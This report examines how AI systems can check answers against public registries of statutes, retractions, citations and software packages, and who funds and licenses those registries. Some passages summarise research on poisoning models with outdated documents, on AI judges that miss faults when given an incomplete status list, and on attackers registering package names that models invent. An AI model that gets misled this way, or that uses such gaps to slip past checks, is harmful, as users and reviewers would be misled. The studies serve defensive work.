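Statutes are easier if the registry keeps old versions. The standard French corporate tax rate was 33⅓ percent in 2018 and fell in steps to 25 percent in 2022, but the article that sets it was numbered 219 throughout. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 32,436 dated versions of French tax provisions from the government's Légifrance service and wrote 209 questions whose answers depended on the law at a given date. Eleven models averaged 3.0 percent correct from memory and 2.7 percent when given the current text. With a search over the dated versions, they reached 98.3 percent.

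The first two scores are low by design, because the researchers kept only questions that no model could answer from memory and whose answers were almost never in the current text. The third score is more informative, because it shows that a model rarely gets the answer wrong once it has the version for the right date.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a study of Thai law, shows better how much this matters on more ordinary questions. It tested models with the text in force at the time of a decision and with today's text. Using the text from the time of the decision made almost no difference where the law hadn't changed. It raised scores where the legislature had amended the section, and the gain was about three times as large for repealed sections. In 331 of the 759 questions about amended sections, only the wording had changed, and using the current text didn't lower the models' scores.

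A registry of statutes should therefore accept a date along with the section number. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) says the system should return the text in force on that date, or state that none was in force. It shouldn't return the current version instead.

Retired medical codes need the same treatment. SNOMED keeps them in its releases but marks them inactive, often with a pointer to a replacement, so software has to check the status field as well as whether the code exists.

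#### Retracted papers

Retraction data is free and fairly complete. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked up 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex and found that it flagged 392 of them. AI systems often don't use this information. Gracia also estimates that peS2o, a public collection of papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that the collection contains no mention of the retraction for 79 percent of them.

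Models rarely identify retracted papers from memory either. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models, without web access, on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models described 82 to 88 percent of them as not retracted. They almost never described a sound paper as retracted.

AI search tools can check whether a paper has been retracted, but in 2025 many didn't. MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, in an article archived by the AI Incident Database. Elicit cited 5 of the papers without mentioning the retractions, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. Consensus has since added retraction data. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine tools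 on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked five questions about each paper, including whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for 8 papers. Three tools made for researchers, including Consensus, didn't do so for any paper. The researchers suggest that such tools rely on fixed databases that aren't updated often enough, though they couldn't confirm this.

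Developers could routinely measure how often AI models cite retracted papers as support. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score equal to 1 minus the share of supporting citations that go to retracted papers without a warning. Software can calculate it from Retraction Watch and Crossref data once someone has marked which citations support a claim.

### Do models act on a status warning?

Large models usually choose a corrected text over the original when the correction is clearly labelled. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected passages for 59 errors in European Union law. Without labels, the models chose the corrected text 53 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. When each passage was dated and the correction was labelled as one, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time. The smallest, Mistral 7B, reached only 65 percent. The task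 was easy because the label nearly revealed the answer, but a registry can supply that label.

A date without a label helps much less. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 pieces of official guidance or law that had since changed. They gave models an outdated document on questions the models had already answered correctly without it. Even when the prompt didn't tell them to trust the document, Llama changed 30 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones and Qwen 37 percent. For 50 of the items, the researchers then changed only the date the question referred to, which had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen 72B gave the right answer for both dates on all 50 items, and Llama 70B on 47 to 50, depending on the format. A record should therefore give the date it stopped applying as well as its publication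 date.

A status record with gaps is more worrying. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested how well models check other models' answers, using RFCs, the numbered documents that set internet standards. Each faulty answer cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced. The checking model saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. In some runs it also saw a line from a list of replacements, but the researchers had deleted half the list's entries. The deletions affected 24 of the faults, and the table shows how many of those each model caught.

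| Model | No list | Listed as "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the list is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Gemini could work out from the two documents that one had replaced the other, but when an incomplete list suggested otherwise, it passed 23 of the 24 faulty answers. The wording "no replacement recorded" was strictly true but hardly helped.

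Telling the models that the list was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of them, but it also brought back GPT-5.5's false alarms. Without the list, GPT-5.5 had wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer one had updated without replacing. It flagged none of them with the list, and 8 again when the warning was added. The warning seems to have made the models disregard the list, including its correct entries. A general disclaimer that a registry may be incomplete would probably have the same effect. A status field on each record, such as "checked for later changes up to 1 November 2026", might work better, but nobody seems to have tested one.

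With a complete list, each of the four models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. Ordinary code that reads the list would catch all 48, so a developer with a reliable status record doesn't need a model to catch them.

### Invented records that enter the registry

The coverage formula assumes that no invented citation matches a record. That assumption gets weaker when inventions acquire entries of their own.

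Google Scholar lists works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a made-up reference can get an entry once someone publishes it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that they couldn't link to any real publication but that other papers already cite. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a Google Scholar listing for a nonexistent ACL 2024 conference paper. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, argues that made-up references are older than chatbots, and discusses one with 43 citations. *GhostCite* (2026) found one invalid citation repeated in 16 papers at major AI conferences. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on nonexistent researchers too, with names such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

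If one in ten invented citations had an entry in some registry, then at GPT-5.1's rate of invention and 99 percent coverage, fewer than 1 percent of matched citations would be fake. Readers would have the least reason to recheck these fakes because they match an entry.

The remedy is to show where each record came from. A checker can accept a Crossref record because a publisher deposited it, but treat a Google Scholar entry as unconfirmed because it may come only from someone else's bibliography. A dishonest publisher could still deposit a worthless paper, but at least that paper would exist and someone could read it.

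#### Software packages

Contamination is more dangerous in software registries. PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript let anyone publish a package under an unused name, and models suggest many such names. When a user asked for help with one nonexistent package, 16 of the 17 models in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) treated it as real. If someone later publishes a harmful package under one of these names, a registry check will pass.

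Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, examined nearly 200,000 responses from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. That is about the same as the rate for the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented the same 104 names. Smaller open models invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports rates of 38–48 percent for the smaller models in three families and 18–28 percent for the larger ones.

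Of 2,282 package names that didn't exist when the models produced them, people had registered only 25 about six months later. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malicious.

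Both registries have defences. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some variant spellings as the same name, but it told Churilov that 41 of the names on an earlier version of the list were still open to registration. When npm removes a malicious package, it can leave a placeholder that stops anyone else from taking the name. The placeholder is also a permanent notice, but a program that checks only whether the name exists will find that it does and miss the notice. The registry's response should also include the reason for the removal and, for live packages, the creation date, since a package that appeared last week under a name that models have suggested for months deserves suspicion.

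### Copies that differ from the source

Most AI systems work from a copy of a registry, and copies miss corrections. For example, the French version of an EU directive on drivers' working time originally required employers to keep records for at least one year, which the EU later corrected to two. Gracia searched for errors of this kind in EurlexResources, a dataset for training legal models, and found 1,989 of 2,082 (95.5 percent) still uncorrected. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, the scope or something else of substance. Without the changes of scope, which were the hardest to classify, the count is 20. A single AI model did nearly all the classifying.

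An error like this is hard to catch because the wrong text is also official. A reader who checks a model's answer against the directive as first published will find the same mistake there.

Other differences come from copying. *HalluCitation Matters* shows a Semantic Scholar record that cuts off the end of a title listed in full on arXiv. İlter found a *Nature* article credited to "Jo, A.", apparently because software had picked up part of the illustrator's name, Jońca. Accurate copies also go out of date. Churilov first checked package names against lists saved in 2025 and wrongly counted 161 existing packages as invented.

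A copy should therefore carry the source's identifier, the date of copying and a link to any later correction. A digital signature lets software check whether the text has changed since the issuer published it. The US Government Publishing Office signs the PDF files of many federal documents. A signature wouldn't have helped with the directive, though, because the issuer could have signed the wrong text.

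### Records that the issuer changes or removes

Signatures also offer little protection against changes made by the issuer. In 2014 Justice Scalia's dissent in a US Supreme Court case on air pollution misdescribed an earlier case, and the Court replaced the text on its website without announcing the change. Since 2015 it has marked such revisions. In early 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took down web pages and datasets to comply with a presidential order. A federal judge then ordered it to restore some of them. A model that queried the agency for a removed record that week would have found neither the record nor any sign that it had existed.

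When a registry removes a record, it can leave a permanent notice giving the record's identifier and the date and reason for its removal. arXiv does this for withdrawn papers and keeps the earlier versions available. Other organisations can also hold independent copies, as Free Law Project does with federal court filings in its RECAP archive. Those copies also preserve the records if the registry closes for lack of money.

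If two copies differ, someone has to establish which is older. A registry can publish a fingerprint of each version, a short string calculated from the text that changes if the text does, and deposit it with an outside party that records the date. Anyone can then check whether an archived judgment is the one the court first released. Gracia recorded fingerprints of the study's own research plans this way, using the Bitcoin blockchain as the outside party.

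Independent archives that keep every version of a record can undo legitimate removals, such as when courts seal judgments or remove names to protect children, victims and people with old convictions. A notice giving the date and legal ground of the removal, but not the record's contents, lets software report that the record existed and is no longer public. The archives would still have to decide whether to delete their copies when a court asks.

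## Who pays for public registries and keeps them running?

Filling gaps, recording corrections and keeping old versions cost money even when readers pay nothing. The registries in the earlier experiments, and others like them, raise it in five main ways:

| Source of money | Registry | Latest annual income | Who pays | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government appropriation | US National Library of Medicine | About $498 million (2024) | Taxpayers | Congress |
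| User fees | PACER, the US federal courts' online records service | $154.1 million (2025) | Heavy users | The federal judiciary |
| Member fees | Crossref | $14.2 million (2025, projected) | Mostly publishers | A board that members elect |
| Professional levy | CanLII | At least C$3 million (rough estimate) | Canadian lawyers | 14 law societies |
| Donations, memberships and contracts | Free Law Project | $1.35 million (2024) | Customers, members and donors | Mostly the payers themselves |

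These totals aren't comparable because the library's budget includes research grants and PACER's fees also pay for the courts' case management system. The CanLII figure is based on the assumption that Canada's 100,000 or more lawyers each pay about C$30.

### The free-rider problem

Most of the cost of making a record doesn't depend on how many people read it. Free Law Project, for example, has to scan a volume of judgments only once. Each extra reader costs very little, so it makes sense to give everyone access, but then no reader has a strong reason to pay.

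Suppose a free citator would cost $2 million a year and save each of 10,000 law firms $1,000 in subscriptions. The firms would save $10 million in total and could fund the citator for $200 each. But each firm could use it without paying, and if most firms wait for others to pay, nobody will build it. Economists call this the free-rider problem. An AI company that uses a free registry to answer its customers' questions is in the same position.

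### Taxes and user fees

Taxes are the simplest way to fund a public registry, because nearly everyone has to pay them. The National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), runs PubMed, PubChem and DailyMed with tax money. People abroad use them without paying US taxes, but they add little to the cost. Publishers send in PubMed's abstracts and drug companies send in DailyMed's labels, so much of the library's work is processing, linking and hosting records that others wrote.

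Congress funds the National Library of Medicine as a whole, not database by database, so PubMed can lose staff without a vote on PubMed. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Highlights of the Administration's FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that NIH has 4,300 fewer staff than in January 2025. The FDA, which approves most of the prescription labels in DailyMed, has 4,600 fewer. Neither figure shows how many of them worked on databases.

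The money also depends on a yearly political argument. For fiscal year 2027, the president asked Congress to cut the NIH from $47.2 billion to $42.0 billion. The House committee instead proposed $47.3 billion, according to the *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. That is 0.2 percent more than in 2026, which would be a small cut after inflation.

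In 2026, PACER charges readers 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents, and waives the fees for anyone who runs up $30 or less in a quarter. U.S. Courts' *Electronic Public Access Program* reports that 12 percent of PACER's 5.3 million accounts were active in fiscal year 2025, and that 85 percent of active users paid nothing. That leaves roughly 95,000 paying users, who paid an average of about $1,600 each.

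Fees make free riding harder, but they also keep some readers out, and a buyer can still share the document. Free Law Project's RECAP archive grew through such sharing. Its browser extension uploads a copy of each document a user opens on PACER, so the next person can read it for free.

PACER fees fund much more than public access to court records. The programme spent $167.6 million in 2025, including $21.2 million on "public access services", $77.1 million on running and replacing the courts' case management system, and $56.6 million on communications and security. Users sued over this kind of spending, and in 2018 a federal court ruled that the judiciary had used some fees unlawfully. The government agreed to pay $125 million, although U.S. Courts reports that an appeal has delayed the payouts. The judiciary also can't use fees for parts of the new case management system that only court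 staff will use, so Congress provided $10 million for those in 2026.

That new system will cost $700 million to $800 million over six years. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026) announced a fee increase to 12 cents a page for five years from January 1, 2027, with a higher free allowance of $40 a quarter. Existing fees bring in about $147 million a year. Even if use did not fall, the 20 percent increase would add at most about $147 million over the five years, around a fifth of the system's cost. The judiciary began fiscal year 2026 with $166.6 million in savings and plans to spend it all by the end of 2027.

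### Charging publishers or lawyers

Crossref charges the organisations that create records and lets anyone read them for free. A publisher pays yearly dues plus a fee for each record it registers, typically a dollar for a new article. Publishers have a reason to pay because they want readers to find their articles and can't register DOIs with Crossref otherwise.

Crossref's *Highlights of a very busy year* reports 51 staff and 23,600 members in 164 countries. Crossref's income comes to about eight cents a year for each of its 180 million records, and two-thirds of its spending goes on people. Each member has one vote in board elections, whatever it pays. Members in the lowest fee category together bring in $5.8 million, and those in the highest bring in $5 million. Crossref elects smaller and larger members to separate seats, and the 2025 winners included Elsevier and Springer Nature.

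Crossref's costs are growing faster than its income, though it describes its finances as healthy. In 2025 income rose 8 percent and operating expenses rose 14 percent. For 2026 it expects income to rise 2 percent and expenses 16 percent. The fees also create an awkward incentive, because Crossref earns as much from registering a worthless article as a good one. In March 2025 its board changed the membership terms to clarify when Crossref can suspend or expel a member.

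Canada's law societies fund CanLII through their members' fees, and everyone else can read it for free. Lawyers must belong to a society to practise, and each society passes part of the yearly fee to CanLII, so no lawyer can leave colleagues to pay. In 2025 the Law Society of Alberta (2025) put C$30.69 of each C$2,640 fee, about 1 percent, towards CanLII. The Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law* (2026) reports nearly 23 million visits to the site in 2025.

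The Federation of Law Societies of Canada founded CanLII in 2001, according to the federation's *New CanLII Board Appointments*. CanLII owns Lexum, the company that builds its technology, so it depends less on an outside supplier than most non-profits do. However, any large new project needs the support of many law societies.

AI has made CanLII more expensive to run. The Law Society of British Columbia's *Overview of 2026 fees* reports that the province's CanLII levy is rising from C$40 to C$50 a lawyer, for a total of C$769,000, partly to pay for an AI search tool. Ontario's law society is also contributing, according to Law Times' *LSO's 2026 budget boosts licensee fees, backs CanLII artificial intelligence project*, which doesn't give the amount. Grants from law foundations help pay for AI summaries of cases and statutes.

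### Free Law Project's customers and donors

Free Law Project, which can't tax anyone or require lawyers to join, got 77 percent of its 2024 income from fees for services. Its tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Free Law Project*, shows that these fees rose from $418,000 the year before to $1.04 million. Contributions brought in $293,000. The organization had four employees and a board of three that year. The return doesn't include the customers' names or what they bought.

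The organisation spent just under $1 million that year, including $494,000 on information technology, which was more than it spent on staff pay and benefits. With a budget this small, it has little money for editors, so it relies on volunteers to mark up examples for its citator.

To address the free-rider problem, Free Law Project gives away ordinary use of CourtListener and sells heavier use to members and companies. *Access to Justice*, also from Free Law Project, describes a free group membership for non-profit legal services, so the charge falls mainly on those who can afford it. A company that stays within the free limits pays nothing, however much money it makes from answers that rely on CourtListener.

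### Why curation stays expensive

An AI model can read a judgment for very little money, and some curation has become cheap as well. The National Library of Medicine has used software to assign most of PubMed's subject headings since 2022, with people reviewing a selection. Free Law Project used AI to transcribe more than three million minutes of court hearings. Even at a dollar a minute, human transcribers would have cost more than twice its 2024 income.

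Someone first has to obtain the record, which for older case law means finding the printed volume and scanning it. When two copies differ, someone has to find out which is right, and often only the court or publisher can settle it. Registries also receive enquiries. Crossref received 36,800 from members in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, including 13,000 about technical matters.

Editors also have to be paid to check a model's work, even when the model reads almost for free. Suppose a model reads a million citations for a citator, decides whether each one weakens the earlier case, and is right 99 percent of the time. It makes 10,000 mistakes, and nobody knows where they are. If it marks 5 percent of its decisions as doubtful and an editor spends six minutes on each, the editor needs 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Any mistakes among the other 950,000 decisions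 stay in the citator. Making the model free wouldn't reduce the editor's hours, but making it more accurate or better at identifying its own mistakes would.

In 2023 Crossref paid $175,000 for the Retraction Watch database and agreed to pay the non-profit behind it $120,000 a year, rising by 5 percent annually, to keep it up to date. Most retraction notices are already public, so the money pays people to find them, record the reasons and link them to the right papers.

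UniProt, the protein database, has had to settle for having curators review about 570,000 entries by hand and leaving well over 100 million others with only automatic annotations. It labels the two groups differently, so a program can tell which entries an expert has checked.

Curators can also fall behind because submissions increase, even if they work as fast as before. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and product details to reports of software flaws, built up a large backlog in early 2024. By March 2025 its staff were processing reports at their earlier rate again, but the number of reports had risen 32 percent in 2024, so the backlog kept growing. If AI makes it easier to find flaws or write papers, curators will have more records to check.

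### When a funder withdraws

The vulnerability database depends on another registry, the CVE programme, which nearly lost its funding in April 2025. The programme gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a flaw in the widely used program Log4j, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Hundreds of companies assign identifiers for flaws in their own products at their own expense, but the central work depended on that contract.

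On April 15, MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it at the last moment, for 11 months, and the service didn't stop. On April 16, several board members announced a CVE Foundation to end the programme's reliance on one government. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May, which it had been planning since before the contract nearly expired. In September, CISA published a plan to keep leading the programme and look for additional funding.

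More funders would make another near-lapse less likely, but separate registries could give the same flaw different numbers, the problem that CVE exists to solve. A company could then fix the flaw under one number and still appear exposed under the other.

Some scientific databases have lost their government funding. In May 2025 the US government terminated grants to Harvard, including one that supported FlyBase, a database of fruit fly genes. FlyBase lost staff and asked the laboratories that use it for donations. The same month, the US weather agency NOAA stopped updating its record of disasters that cost at least a billion dollars. Climate Central, a non-profit, hired the scientist who had led that work and relaunched the record in October.

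ChEMBL and UniProt each have more than one funder. ChEMBL is run by the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge, part of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which nearly 30 governments fund through contributions planned five years at a time. ChEMBL has also relied on grants from the British charity Wellcome. This mix protects it from changes in any one government's yearly budget, though the grants still expire. UniProt, which European and Swiss institutions run with an American partner, is more exposed to US government decisions because the NIH is one of its main funders.

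Archived copies don't replace a funder, because nobody adds new records to them or corrects old ones.

### What AI traffic costs

Most people who visit a website want the same few pages, and the server can keep those ready. A crawler, a program that copies pages in bulk, also requests pages that nobody has opened for years. Fetching those from the main database takes the server more work. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made up about 35 percent of its page views but 65 percent of the traffic that used the most resources.

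Crossref moved its systems to Amazon's cloud in July 2025 and expects to pay about $2 million for hosting there in 2026, roughly 14 percent of its income. It attributes most of that cost to queries from other people's software, but doesn't break the queries down by type of user, so AI's share is unknown. Free Law Project served more than 800 million downloads and 100 million requests from software in 2025, and says keeping up with growing use is "difficult and expensive".

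AI agents also send more queries than a person would. At GPT-5's pace in the Princeton test, a brief with 20 citations would take about 150 steps in CourtListener. If each step sent one request, about 670,000 such briefs would produce as many requests as CourtListener's programming interface handled in 2025.

Registries respond mostly by limiting use. In December 2025 Crossref revised the limits on its free service and left those for paying subscribers unchanged. It also publishes a file of all its records each year, which a company can download once instead of sending millions of queries. So (2026) reports in *Canadian Legal Information Institute unveils AI-powered search assistant CanLII Search+* that CanLII's AI search tool allows each user four analyses and ten generated search queries a day.

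A limit doesn't always stop bulk copying. In 2024 CanLII sued Caseway AI, a legal chatbot company, alleging that it had downloaded more than 3.5 million records (Singh, 2024, *CanLII sues AI-based legal research platform for alleged data scraping and copyright violations*). The two settled in March 2026 on confidential terms (So, 2026, *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI*), so outsiders can't tell whether Caseway paid anything towards the registry.

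### What AI companies give back

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division awarded Free Law Project a $150,000 grant, equal to about 11 percent of Free Law Project's 2024 income. Frank (2025), in *Free Law Project Named Winner of 2025 Amazon Web Services Imagine Grant*, says the grant will support a guide for people without lawyers and a new justice division, not the case-law database. Free Law Project describes the money as unrestricted, so it could presumably spend some on other work. Amazon earns far more from registries than it gave in this grant. Crossref's cloud bill for 2026 alone will be about 13 times the size of the grant.

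Anthropic's known contribution is engineering and publicity. It created MCP, the standard that CourtListener's connector uses, and in May 2026 it listed the connector in Claude's directory as part of a larger legal launch. Free Law Project built and runs the server. LawNext's report on the launch mentions no payment by Anthropic.

Google's arrangement is similar. In August 2026 CourtListener became available in Gemini Enterprise for Legal, a Google Cloud product for law firms and corporate legal departments. *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (Free Law Project, 2026) gives no financial terms, including whether Google pays a fee, provides free computing or guarantees any amount of business. It directs interested legal teams to group memberships, which suggests that Free Law Project hopes to earn money from Google's customers.

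The connector makes charging heavy users easier than crawling does. Each user has to sign in with a CourtListener account, as Free Law Project explains, so the organisation can see who uses it heavily and ask them to pay. But suppose 1,000 lawyers each make a few queries a day through Claude. None of them may reach the limit for free users, yet together their queries put a real load on the server, and the access makes Claude more useful to Anthropic's customers. Charging individual accounts wouldn't recover any of that value from Anthropic.

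AI companies pay for freely available information when the paid service is better than the free one. Wikimedia sells fast, reliable access to Wikipedia's content, which anyone can copy for free. Google has been a customer since 2022, and in January 2026 Wikimedia also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. Crossref's paid tier works the same way. A registry can sell guaranteed capacity or prompt notice of corrections without charging for the records.

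Free Law Project's tax returns will eventually show whether its income rose after the two launches. It signed its 2024 return in November 2025, so its 2026 return may not appear until late 2027. The public version will give total fees and contributions without naming donors, so outsiders won't be able to tell what Anthropic or Google paid unless one of the parties publishes the terms.

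## Which licences, fees and copyrights limit access?

Copyright, contracts and fees can each prevent software from using a correct record. For example, nobody owns the text of a federal appeals court opinion on Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters owns the summaries printed above it. The customer's contract also restricts automated copying, and the subscription costs money. A developer who gets past one of these barriers may still be stopped by another.

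| Barrier | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the text | A private building standard that a city has made law | A court ruling or a new statute |
| Rights in added material | Westlaw's summaries of opinions | Writing new summaries |
| Contract terms | CanLII's ban on automated access | Permission from the registry |
| Charges | PACER's fee per page | Another source of money |

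### Copyright in the law itself

US courts have held since the nineteenth century that judges can't own the copyright in their opinions. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to legislators. Georgia's official code included notes under each statute, such as summaries of court decisions. LexisNexis wrote the notes for a state commission, and Georgia claimed copyright in them but not in the statutes. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, posted the whole code online, and the state sued.

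The Court ruled against Georgia by five votes to four. It based its decision on who the author was, not on whether the notes had legal force. Under copyright law, officials with the power to make law can't count as authors when they produce work in that job. The commission was an arm of the legislature, so its notes were free to copy. Notes that a company writes independently are still protected.

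The ruling has already affected an AI tool. DingDuff, a free connector built by two Texas lawyers, gives Claude access to statutes as well as to CourtListener's opinions. One of the lawyers, Kyle Dingman, told LawNext that the ruling made it possible to include states such as Vermont and Arizona, whose codes LexisNexis and Westlaw publish. But the team still had to gather the statutes from separate sources. Some states offer a clean feed, while for others the team had to copy every section from a website and track the amendments.

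#### Standards written into law

Many building and safety laws refer to standards written by private organisations instead of spelling out the technical rules, so anyone who wants to know what the law requires has to read those standards. One such organisation, ASTM, gets about 70 percent of its revenue from selling standards.

In April 2024 the website UpCodes posted ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium for anyone with a free account. The International Building Code refers to all ten, and Philadelphia has adopted that code as law. ASTM sued and asked for an order to take the standards down while the case continued. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, refused the order in April 2026. *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (Restrepo, 2026) held that the copying was probably fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed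 uses. The court reasoned that UpCodes posts the standards to show what the law is, while ASTM publishes them as current best practice. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned the same way in 2023 about a non-profit's copies of 184 standards.

ASTM has updated nine of the ten standards since the building code adopted them, but UpCodes still displays the old versions because its purpose is to show the current law. A model that used ASTM's latest edition could therefore give a Philadelphia builder the wrong requirement.

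The case isn't over. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) lists the result as a preliminary finding and notes that the court lacked information on how much the copying hurts ASTM's sales. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that the court confused UpCodes' stated mission with the purpose of its copying.

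Congress may settle the question instead. The Pro Codes Act, which senators reintroduced in March 2026, would let a standard keep its copyright after being adopted into law if the public can read it free online, according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) describes the bill as a response to decades of litigation.

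Standards organisations disagree about the bill. In testimony to Congress, Pauley of the fire-safety body NFPA supported it because it confirms the copyright that NFPA relies on. Venneri, for the engineering society ASME, argued that compulsory free posting suits some organisations' business models and undermines others'. ARL, an association of research libraries, opposes the bill on the grounds that standards written into law already belong to the public.

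The bill's effect on AI systems depends largely on what "free to read" means. A web page that a builder can read for free may still forbid copying or block software. In that case, the bill would remove the charge for people, but copyright, and possibly a contract, would still restrict a citation checker.

### Headnotes and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of each point of law in an opinion. Under their guidelines, they should keep each headnote within 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language. Headnotes are useful for training a search engine because each one links to the passage it summarises.

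Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, wanted a search engine that could answer lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The finished search engine displayed only text from opinions, which are not under copyright.

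On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use wasn't fair, because Ross copied them to build a direct competitor. The lower court had found infringement of 2,243 headnotes whose wording was much closer to the memo questions than to the opinions.

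Less than six months earlier, the same court had let UpCodes copy entire standards. The rulings are compatible because a standard adopted by a city is legally binding, unlike a headnote. UpCodes can't show what the law is without copying the standard, whereas Ross could have paid people to write questions from the opinions.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea. The objection is somewhat persuasive for headnotes that stay close to a judge's own sentence, as the guidelines encourage.

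Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The ruling stands for now. The panel stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI suits to test how far the ruling reaches.

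Developers can still use the opinions themselves after the decision, and a program that checks whether a case exists needs only those. The decision mainly affects tools that need editorial judgment, such as citators. A free citator can learn from examples that volunteers mark up, but this is slow, and copying Westlaw's summaries to save time would now be very risky.

### Page numbers and private identifiers

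Missing page breaks in free databases are one reason GPT-5 caught only 18.2 percent of wrong page references in the Princeton test. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post on the same research, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that courts provide free access to all published series of opinions.

The main obstacle to using West's page numbers is probably the difficulty of getting them, rather than copyright. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that a competitor's use of the numbers probably infringed copyright. But in 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that hard work alone doesn't earn copyright protection, and in 1998 another appeals court allowed competitors to insert the numbers into their own copies of opinions. Westlaw's customers can't copy the numbers in bulk, so someone has to scan the printed books. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project did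 this for millions of older opinions and recorded where the pages fell.

Westlaw numbers such as 1996 WL 451054 cause a related problem, because Westlaw often assigns them to opinions that aren't in any printed series. Liu and colleagues report that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find 129 genuine citations in the Princeton test. GPT-5 confirmed 24 of these through other searches and left 60 unresolved.

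Courts can avoid both problems by numbering their own decisions. English judgments carry a neutral citation, which the court assigns and no publisher controls. "[2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin)" identifies *Ayinde*, and numbered paragraphs replace page references. Some US states have similar systems, but the federal courts generally don't.

### PACER's charges

The *Electronic Public Access Fee Schedule* (2019) caps PACER's charge for a case document at thirty pages, so a long brief will cost $3.60 at the new rate of 12 cents a page if the cap stays the same. A lawyer can easily pay that, but the fees are a serious obstacle for software that needs millions of documents. The archive holds about two billion documents, so one page of each would cost about $240 million.

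PACER doesn't charge for written opinions. Its fees mostly apply to briefs, evidence, transcripts and docket sheets (lists of everything filed in a case). A docket sheet can show that a judge later withdrew an order, so the fees are a bigger obstacle to finding out what happened in a case than to checking whether a cited opinion exists.

In *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away*, written for Free Law Project, Reitman (2026) says PACER users first paid by the minute over a telephone line, then 7 cents a page, then 8, then 10. She doubts the new increase will be as temporary as the courts say. U.S. Courts' *Temporary Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027* (2026) defends the increase as the first in nearly 15 years and says it won't affect the great majority of individual users. Eslinger (2026), in *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades*, reports that the judiciary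 also needs the money to make the system more secure.

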